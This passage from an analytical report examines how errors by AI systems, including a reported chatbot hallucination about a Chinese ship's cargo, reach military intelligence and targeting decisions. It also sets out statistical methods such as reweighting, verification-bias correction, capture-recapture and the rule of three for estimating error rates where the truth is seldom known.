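Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably includes many people whose first answer was already right. They write that they looked for advice that contradicted the first answer, but their analysis has 516 trials, nearly as many as would have had AI advice of any kind. With 236 cadets in five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, that total would be about 524. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the program from confidence in one's own answer.

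Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. Officers who respond to such labels are behaving sensibly, provided the labels are true. But a vendor's claim of a "near-zero" hallucination rate would presumably make them less watchful even if nobody had confirmed it.

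Good performance may have a similar effect, because a checker who has found no errors for a month has little reason to expect one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

Fatal accidents have happened both when operators rejected correct information from their systems and when they trusted wrong information. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Kane and Chaudhry recount that in 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely in an automatic mode, which had led operators to trust them, and a Pentagon advisory panel found that the operators had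 no way to question the sensor reports. Telling operators to be more sceptical of their systems might have helped in 2003 but made things worse in 1988.

### The false report on a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes the best-known case of a language model's error in an intelligence report. The events took place that spring, during the war with Iran. The account relies on unnamed sources, four of them according to The Indian Express, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved answered CNN's request for comment.

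An analyst at US Special Operations Command was interested in a Chinese ship crossing the Middle East. The underlying intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst gave a chatbot details from the ship's manifest, other public information and classified signals intelligence (information from intercepted communications). The chatbot's answer was that the cargo included nuclear weapons components.

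Next, the analyst had AI write up this answer as a report in the standard intelligence format, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. The report circulated across the military, which prepared to intercept the ship. Armed service members got ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the mistake.

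The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Readers may think to check a claim in a chatbot's answer, but in a standard report the same claim looks as if an analyst has already checked it. Most of the people who received the report could not see the manifest or the intercepts. It is unknown whether anyone reviewed the report before it went out, or whether the analyst doubted the chatbot's conclusion.

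Other gaps make the error hard to classify. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The model may have invented the components, which would be a fabrication, or it may have misread an ambiguous item in the manifest, such as a machine part with both civilian and nuclear uses. A misreading of that kind would be closer to those that researchers found in legal research tools, and a better archive search would not have prevented it.

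Some later accounts go further than the evidence. Engadget wrote that the US nearly attacked the ship, and TechRadar wrote of a near "invasion", but the sources described plans to intercept and board it. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Readers can also easily mistake the date of CNN's article for the date of the incident.

The checks arguably worked, since nobody boarded the ship, but this claim was unusually likely to get a second look because acting on it meant confronting China. A false statement about which of two warehouses holds ammunition would attract much less attention. One of CNN's sources said, without giving a number, that similar hallucinations had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Others said that AI was adding to the pressure on analysts to produce reports faster.

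### Twenty seconds for each name

The Israeli system Lavender is relevant here because of how people reportedly checked its output, although its errors are not hallucinations. Kane and Chaudhry cite +972 Magazine's finding that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision.

At that pace, one person would have needed about 206 hours, or five working weeks, to review all 37,000 names on the list. The officers' estimated error rate of 10% would mean that 3,700 of those names were wrong. It is unclear whether the officers were estimating errors before or after the review. A good review could have reduced the number if the estimate was for errors before it, but otherwise those 3,700 people had already been through the check.

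Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, write that the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept. More time and training should help if reviewers deferred to the machine, but if commanders knowingly accepted a one-in-ten chance of error, a careful reviewer could follow the rules and still approve many wrong names. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth without the review records.

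### The school in Minab

Nobody has published evidence that a model fabricated anything about the school in Minab, Iran, that was struck on the first day of the war, although the strike is sometimes cited as an AI error. Accounts differ even on the number of deaths, from 156 people to at least 165 schoolgirls.

The analyst's note about the former naval site dated from 2019 and never reached the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards but never updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. The satellite images in use were seven years old.

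How far AI contributed is in dispute. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), an internal American report blamed human error and denied that technology was the cause. Natali Gbele, the legal researcher who wrote the article, replies that human error can't be separated so neatly from the systems that process the intelligence people see. Maven and Claude reportedly helped process that intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that some critics blamed mistakes in the campaign on over-reliance on AI. This is possible, and the Vals test on images of Minab shows that some current models can mistake the school for a military target. But a person reading the same old database entry would have made the same mistake, and outdated data is enough to explain what happened.

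The Minab error was also easy to check. Gbele cites the lawyer Marko Milanovic's point that journalists identified the building as a school from public sources alone. Several reviews still failed, probably because the reviewers kept consulting the same information. Suppose each of three reviewers catches 60% of errors. If they work from separate sources, about 6% of errors get past all three. If they all read the same outdated record, the second and third reviewers may catch nothing that the first one missed.

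The US struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days, and that speed made a fresh look at any one of them less likely. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses such a pace can't use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. Automation could also help catch errors. Some targeting experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times hope that software will compare target lists with services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. Such a check would use a separate source, which the earlier reviews seem to have lacked.

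### What military safeguards add

Military checking has strengths as well as failures. American intelligence agencies adopted common standards for analysis after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and analysts' mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* describes the nine standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 and the methods behind them, which encourage analysts to show their work and guard against their own biases. A lawyer's brief gets no similar treatment before filing unless the firm requires it.

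When analysts show their work, more of their claims can be checked, at least by colleagues with the right clearance. The article also warns that the standards may become a bureaucratic performance. A model could make this worse by supplying a neat source line for every sentence, whether or not the source supports it.

Reports normally also go through other people. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* lists coordination between agencies, validation of sources and approval of the final product, which can take hours or days. A colleague in another agency with different sources is the nearest thing intelligence has to an opposing lawyer, but she can do little to catch errors if the report goes out before she reads it. The article, however, treats the delay mainly as something to modernise. Some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers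 with minimal human involvement, and the CIA has produced its first fully autonomous intelligence report, according to its deputy director, Michael Ellis, in The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Ellis says people will still make the important decisions, but his analysts have yet to work out how to validate and cite what a model contributes.

Of the other safeguards in targeting doctrine, positive identification is probably the most valuable against a model's errors, provided it involves new evidence about the target. A legal review is less likely to catch a fabrication, because the lawyer decides whether a strike on the target as described would be lawful and usually has to take the description from someone else.

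Another procedure, target vetting, tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. A former senior official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone did it for the school in Minab. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, but also that by 2017 he could already barely find people for targeting jobs. The safeguards need trained staff with time to use them.

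### Errors that remain after checking

A simple formula brings these differences together. Let *e* be the error rate, *c* the share of statements that someone is able to check before a decision, and *d* the detection rate, meaning the share of errors that checkers find among those statements. Checkers then remove a fraction *cd* of the errors, and the residual error is

*e*(1 − *cd*)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements for a law firm and 1,000 for an intelligence unit, and 10% of each set are false. The law firm can check 95% of its statements (*c*) and finds 90% of the errors among them (*d*). The intelligence unit can check 30% and finds 60%. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has published measurements of *c* or *d* for intelligence reports. But the detection rates are within the range of the experiments, in which the most experienced radiologists corrected fewer than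 half of the wrong suggestions and cadets resisted about nine-tenths of the wrong advice.

| | Law firm | Intelligence unit |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 100 | 100 |
| Checkable share (*c*) | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Errors found | About 86 | 18 |
| Errors left | About 14 | 82 |

The intelligence unit is left with nearly six times as many errors, although the model is equally good in both places. More careful checking would help only a little. If the checkers found every error they were able to check, 70 would remain. Doubling the checkable share to 60%, without improving the checkers, would leave 64. In this example, letting more reviewers see the sources removes more errors than any extra diligence from reviewers who can't see them.

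The formula assumes that errors are equally common in statements people can check and statements they can't. More errors probably go uncaught than it predicts, because models make more errors about facts that few documents record. If 5% of the 300 checkable statements and 12% of the other 700 were false, there would still be about 100 errors in total, but checkers would find only nine.

It also treats the error rate and the detection rate as independent, although research on consistently accurate systems suggests that people check less carefully as a model improves.

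Counting only the errors that people find would wrongly suggest that the intelligence unit has the smaller problem. The law firm would record 86 errors in 1,000 statements and might complain to the vendor. The intelligence unit would record 18 and could report an error rate of 1.8% in good faith, while 82 false statements remained in its files.

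## How to carry a rate over and estimate error where the truth is seldom known

An intelligence unit that finds few of its errors can't learn its error rate by counting them. It can adjust civilian rates to its own work, or it can use the errors it has found to estimate how many it has missed. Both approaches use ordinary statistics, but they depend on assumptions that often don't hold in military work.

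### Reweighting by type of task

An overall error rate is an average over different kinds of work. If a model errs more on some kinds than on others, its overall rate changes with the mix of work, even though the model stays the same. Statisticians adjust for this by reweighting. They split the work into types, take the error rate for each type from existing tests, multiply it by that type's share of the new work and add up the results:

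military error rate = Σ (error rate for type *k*) × (military share of type *k*)

The figures in this example are illustrative, and all the rates are per answer.

| Type of task | Error rate | Civilian share | Adds | Military share | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of supplied documents | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 50% | 1% |
| Questions answered from memory | 40% | 15% | 6% | 30% | 12% |
| Questions with a false premise | 60% | 5% | 3% | 20% | 12% |
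| All work | | 100% | 10.6% | 100% | 25% |

An officer who borrowed the civilian average of 10.6% would expect fewer than half the errors he actually gets.

A unit can also use the table to decide what to test for itself. If the true error rate for summaries were 4% instead of 2%, the military total would rise by only one point, to 26%. If the rate for false premises were 80% instead of 60%, the total would rise to 29%. A unit that can run only one small test should probably test false premises, even though summaries are half of its work.

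Reweighting assumes that each type has the same error rate in both settings, which is doubtful for military work. The 2% rate for summaries may come from tests on news articles, and it may not hold for summaries of intercepted messages full of call signs and abbreviations. Splitting summaries into finer types would help, but each type would then need its own measured rate.

The calculation also assumes that no type of work is missing. Fusion, in which a model combines several sources into one account, has no close match in most civilian tests. Suppose it makes up 10% of the military work and the other types shrink in proportion. The three known types then contribute 22.5 points and fusion adds between 0 and 10 points, so the overall rate is between 22.5% and 32.5%, which is still a useful range. If fusion were half of the work, the range would be 12.5% to 62.5%, which is too wide to be useful.

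The share of each type of prompt in military use is uncertain too, since the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a breakdown of what its staff ask chatbots to do. It could produce one with fairly little effort by sorting a random sample of prompts into types. Most of that sorting wouldn't require knowing the right answers, although spotting a false premise sometimes would.

### What has to be the same in both places

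*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out when a result from one population holds in another, a property called transportability. The theory concerns causal effects, such as the effect of a treatment, so it applies to error rates only by analogy, but its simplest formula is the same weighted sum.

In one example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond the same way in both cities, the researchers can average the Los Angeles effects for each age group, weighting each by that group's share of New York's population.

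Now suppose the researchers recorded each person's language skills instead of their age. Skill doesn't affect how people respond, but it is correlated with age, which does. New Yorkers may be much older or younger than people in Los Angeles with the same skill level, and so respond differently. Reweighting by skill can then give the wrong answer, even with perfect data on skill in both cities.

An error rate for one type of task may not carry over from civilian to military use if the mix of easy and hard questions differs. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions about well-known organisations and 50% of questions about obscure ones, and a test groups them all as "questions about organisations". If 90% of the civilian questions concern well-known organisations, the test gives an error rate of 14%. If only 20% of the military questions do, the military rate is 42%. Grouping the questions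 by how well known the organisation is would fix this, because that is closer to the cause of the errors than the topic is.

Pearl and Bareinboim also discuss groupings that the treatment changes, such as a sign of disease that a drug affects. Each group should then be weighted by its share after treatment. Similarly, analysts who get a chatbot will probably ask it things they would never have asked a colleague, so the military shares should come from records of chatbot use rather than a study of how analysts worked before.

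Bareinboim and Pearl's general method is to draw a diagram of the causes at work and mark every point where the two populations might differ. Leaving a point unmarked amounts to claiming that the process there is the same in both, so people who quote a civilian rate unadjusted assume that every process is the same. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for deciding from such a diagram whether an effect can be carried over. If every point is marked, no effect can be carried over, and people who accept only tests done in a working headquarters come close to marking every point.

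Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because a stated assumption invites criticism. The evaluation of HemingwAI, the program that checks a model's answers against reference documents, depends on an unstated assumption. Adams and Banerjee tested the program on public questions and inferred from the results that it would give a more reliable signal for later decisions. That inference holds for military use only if the program detects errors about as well in military text as in the public set, which a public benchmark can't show.

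### Rare targets and false alarms

A change in the mix has an especially large effect when a system searches for something rare. If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are hostile, for example, a detector might find 90 of them and wrongly flag 5% of the other 9,900.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

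Only 90 of the 585 alerts are right, or about 15%. Yet the detector classifies 95% of all the vehicles correctly, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. A detector that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the same point with a program that always predicts no terrorist attack, which would be almost perfectly accurate but useless. It advises testers to consider precision (here 15%) and recall (90%) as well, and to ask the system's future users which of the two matters more to them.

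If half of the 10,000 vehicles had been hostile, the same detector would have been right in 95% of its alerts. Developers often test on balanced sets like this to get plenty of examples of each kind. The share of correct alerts in such a test is a poor guide to the share on a road where one vehicle in a hundred is hostile. The 90% detection rate and the 5% false-alarm rate carry over better, but only if the vehicles look much the same to the detector in both places. The Air Force's missile detector failed when the sensor and viewing angle changed.

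Rarity also affects programs that look for hallucinations. Suppose 20 of 1,000 statements are false, and a program catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the true ones. It raises 67 warnings, of which 49 are false alarms. Reviewers who find nearly three-quarters of the warnings baseless may well stop reading them carefully.

### Errors among the outputs nobody checked

People usually choose which outputs to check, and this distorts any rate calculated from the checked ones. Medical statisticians call this partial verification bias. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that researchers still use.

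Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a worked example. Doctors scan 500 patients for cancer, and 100 scans look abnormal. Of those 100 patients, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan therefore caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

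The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, cancer is equally common in those who had a biopsy and those who didn't. About 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans (two-thirds) would then have cancer, as would 50 of the 400 with normal scans (one-eighth). The scan therefore caught 67 of about 117 cancers, or 57%.

The same correction works for an error rate. Suppose a unit produces 1,000 assessments. Reviewers have doubts about 100, check them all and find 40 false. They also check 45 of the other 900, chosen at random, and find 2 false. The correction scales those 2 errors up to 40 among the 900.

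| Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Errors found ÷ all assessments (42 ÷ 1,000) | 4% |
| Errors found ÷ assessments checked (42 ÷ 145) | 29% |
| Corrected (80 ÷ 1,000) | 8% |

The unit could report any of these figures without lying, but only the 8% estimates how often its assessments are false.

That estimate is fragile, because half of it comes from two errors. If the reviewers had found one error among the 45, the corrected rate would be 6%, and with three it would be 10%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in medical studies. In one of their simulations, a study that verified a tenth of its 5,000 patients was about as precise as a study of 100 patients. Checking more of the assessments that look fine would help most, although reviewers will want to spend their time on the doubtful ones.

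A harder problem is that the checked cases may differ from the unchecked ones in ways nobody recorded. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that if doctors decide whom to verify from the test result alone, the test's predictive values (the shares of its positive and negative results that are right) stay unbiased, but they can become biased if doctors also use other information about the patient. The choice of which military claims to check almost always depends on other information, such as whether a drone can reach the place. If nobody ever checks claims about an enemy's intentions, there is no measured error rate to scale up for those claims.

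Newer mathematics hasn't removed this difficulty. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, compared two new corrections with older ones and got similar results. All the methods assume that the decision to verify depends only on what the researchers recorded. In one of the paper's data sets, only 88 of the 900 patients tested for breast cancer had a biopsy.

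Ratings from users are likely to have the same bias. Adams and Banerjee plan to let HemingwAI's users give each claim a thumbs up or down, and to use these ratings to improve the program. Users will probably rate the claims they already know about or find surprising, so the share of thumbs down would not measure the program's error rate.

### Planted errors

One way to measure how well reviewers check is to insert false statements into draft reports and count how many they catch. If they catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 60%. If they also catch 18 real errors in the same drafts, there were probably about 30 real errors, of which they missed about 12.

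This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. People tend to plant obvious mistakes, such as a wrong date, while a model may make subtle ones, such as treating an informant's claim as a finding. If the reviewers catch only 30% of the real errors, the 18 they caught came from about 60, and they missed about 42. It would be better to plant mistakes that the same model made in earlier reports.

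Some of the planted errors should be in statements whose sources the reviewers cannot see, so that the share caught reflects both the detection rate and the share of statements that the reviewers can check. Reviewers who know about the test may also read more closely than usual. Somebody has to remove every planted error before a report goes out, because any left in would be false intelligence that the service itself had written.

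Planting errors in the source documents, as Omar and colleagues did with patient files, tests the model instead of the reviewers.

### Closed cases

A service can also give a model the reports that were available before a past event and compare its answer with what was later learned. An inspection, a captured archive or the end of a war sometimes settles an old intelligence question.

However, the model's training data may already contain the answer. A test could supply the reports from before the 2003 invasion of Iraq and ask whether the country had stockpiles of banned weapons. Any current model's training data will include many statements that inspectors found none, so a correct answer would not show that the model could have judged the reports at the time. Removing names and dates helps a little, but a model may still recognise a famous case.

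Cases settled after the model's training avoid this problem, as do cases whose outcome is still secret. But each new model has usually trained on more recent text, so every release makes some test cases unusable. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time to gather new cases.

Closed cases are also an unusual sample. The truth tends to come out about large events, places that someone could inspect and wars that have ended. People seldom learn whether a particular house was a command post on a particular night. A model's error rate on closed cases therefore has the same bias as a rate calculated only from the outputs people could check.

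### Two reviewers working separately

In a blind double review, two people mark the same outputs without seeing each other's marks. Ideally they also don't know whether a person or a model wrote the text. When two reviewers disagree about whether a statement is false, one of them must be wrong, so their own error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. In a Stanford test of legal tools, reviewers agreed on 85% of outputs. If two reviewers disagree on 15% of outputs, at least 7.5% of all their marks are wrong.

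Agreement doesn't prove that either reviewer is right, since both may have relied on the same outdated record.

The overlap between their findings is more informative. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then seeing how many of a second catch carry marks. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for errors. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors in a set of reports and another finds 24, with 12 errors in common. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If she finds 40% of all errors, her 24 come from a total of about 60:

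30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

Together the reviewers found 42 different errors (30 + 24 − 12), so about 18 remain unseen. This estimate does not require knowing what the unseen errors are.

The estimate is rough because the reviewers found only 12 errors in common, and a standard calculation of the sampling error gives a range of about 42 to 75. The method also assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This often fails because some errors are easy for everyone to see. Suppose the reports really contain 100 errors, but 40 of them concern sources that neither reviewer is cleared to read. The reviewers could still find 30 and 24 of the other 60, with 12 in common. The formula would again give 60, implying that 18 errors remained unfound when there were really 58.

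Reviewers who look for different things have the opposite effect. If one checks dates and the other citations, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high. It will also be too high if they mark true statements as false, since they are unlikely to mark the same ones. In intelligence work, the more serious problem is probably that reviewers miss the same errors.

### A few human checks and many automatic ones

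A program can check thousands of statements in the time a person takes to check a few, but it makes mistakes of its own. A method called prediction-powered inference uses a small random sample of human checks to correct the program's overall result:

estimated rate = program's rate on all outputs + (human rate − program's rate on the sample)

For example, a program checks 10,000 statements and marks 8% as false. People with access to the sources then check a random 400 of the 10,000 and find 12% false, where the program had marked 7%. The program was five points too low on the sample, so adding five points to its 8% gives an estimate of 13% for all 10,000.

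The more closely the program agrees with the human checkers, the more it reduces the margin of error compared with using the human sample alone. If 24 of its 28 flags in the sample were right, the margin would shrink from about 3.2 percentage points to 2.6. Without the program, a unit would need roughly 600 human checks to get the same margin.

The method works even with a poor program, because the human sample corrects the program's errors. But it doesn't correct faults in the human checks, so the result will share those faults if the 400 statements include many that nobody can verify, or if reviewers choose which ones to check. The method is useful where the truth is hard to establish, as with statements that an analyst with the right clearance could check in an hour, but not where the truth is unknown.

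### When reviewers find no errors

A unit may check its model's work and find no errors. Surgeons had a similar experience with the new keyhole operations of the 1990s, when some reported no deaths. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a simple rule for such cases. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*.

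If a unit checks *n* outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. It holds because, if the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 300 checked outputs and no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Kane and Chaudhry report that intelligence officials want to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour, so a 1% error rate would mean about ten bad decisions an hour. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a unit would need about 3,000 checks without an error.

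The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the search was before concluding anything from a count of zero. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the limit for 300 outputs rises from 1% to about 1.7%. The rule also assumes that the outputs are a random sample and that errors don't cluster. If errors cluster within reports, checking 300 statements from six reports may be closer to making six independent checks than 300.

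Treating an upper limit as a best estimate can cause trouble. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such deliberately cautious figures may backfire in later calculations. An example in *The First Positive* shows how sensitive those calculations can be. If a condition affects one person in 250,000, every positive result from a test with no false alarms is right, but only 4.9% are right if the test gives a false alarm for one healthy person in 13,000. Using the rule-of-three limit for 13,000 tests without a false alarm would lower this to 1.7%. A commander who relied on a figure like that might ignore a true warning.

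*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining new data with what is already known, which could include civilian rates. Suppose a unit counts civilian tests of summaries, with their 2% error rate, as equal to 100 of its own checks, including two errors. If it then finds no errors in 300 local checks, it has 2 errors in 400, an estimate of 0.5%. If it counted the civilian tests as 1,000 local checks, it would have 20 errors in 1,300, or about 1.5%. How much weight the civilian tests deserve depends on how similar the work is, which is the transport problem again. The civilian rate matters less as the unit does more checks of its own.

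### Official test guidance

The Pentagon has published guidance that uses several related ideas, though mostly for systems other than language models. According to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, the department's manuals set out what testers must do and its guidebooks explain how.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* took effect in December 2024 and covers operational testing of AI, which means testing under realistic conditions of use. It excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it mature. For other AI, it requires a set of test data that developers never see. This set must represent real operations, include examples unlike the training data and allow for false or faulty inputs. Those requirements would also suit tests with closed cases and planted errors.

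Hiding test data from developers is also less effective for a language model than for an image classifier. A developer who has never seen a set of test questions may still have trained the model on news articles that answer them.

The Department of Defense's guidebook of February 2025 likewise leaves the emerging problems of testing generative AI to future releases, but some of its advice would still be useful for language models. One of its questions is which other missions a data set is suitable for, which is a practical version of the transportability question. It also advises testers to watch for drift, a fall in performance as conditions change, by comparing recent inputs with the data used for training and testing. Testers can do this without knowing the right answers, and records of those inputs could also supply the task shares for reweighting. The guidebook notes that a system may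 need extra equipment, not required for any single mission, to record its inputs and outputs.

By August 2026, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published only draft guidance on automated benchmarks for language models, according to Kane and Chaudhry. A presidential memorandum of 5 June had ordered standardised testing methods, but it did not name an office responsible for AI reliability or direct any funding to that work.

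For now, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon depends on benchmarks that vendors provide. A military user can reweight a vendor's results to match its own mix of work only if the vendor publishes them separately for each type of task, rather than as a single average such as Primer's 0.3%.
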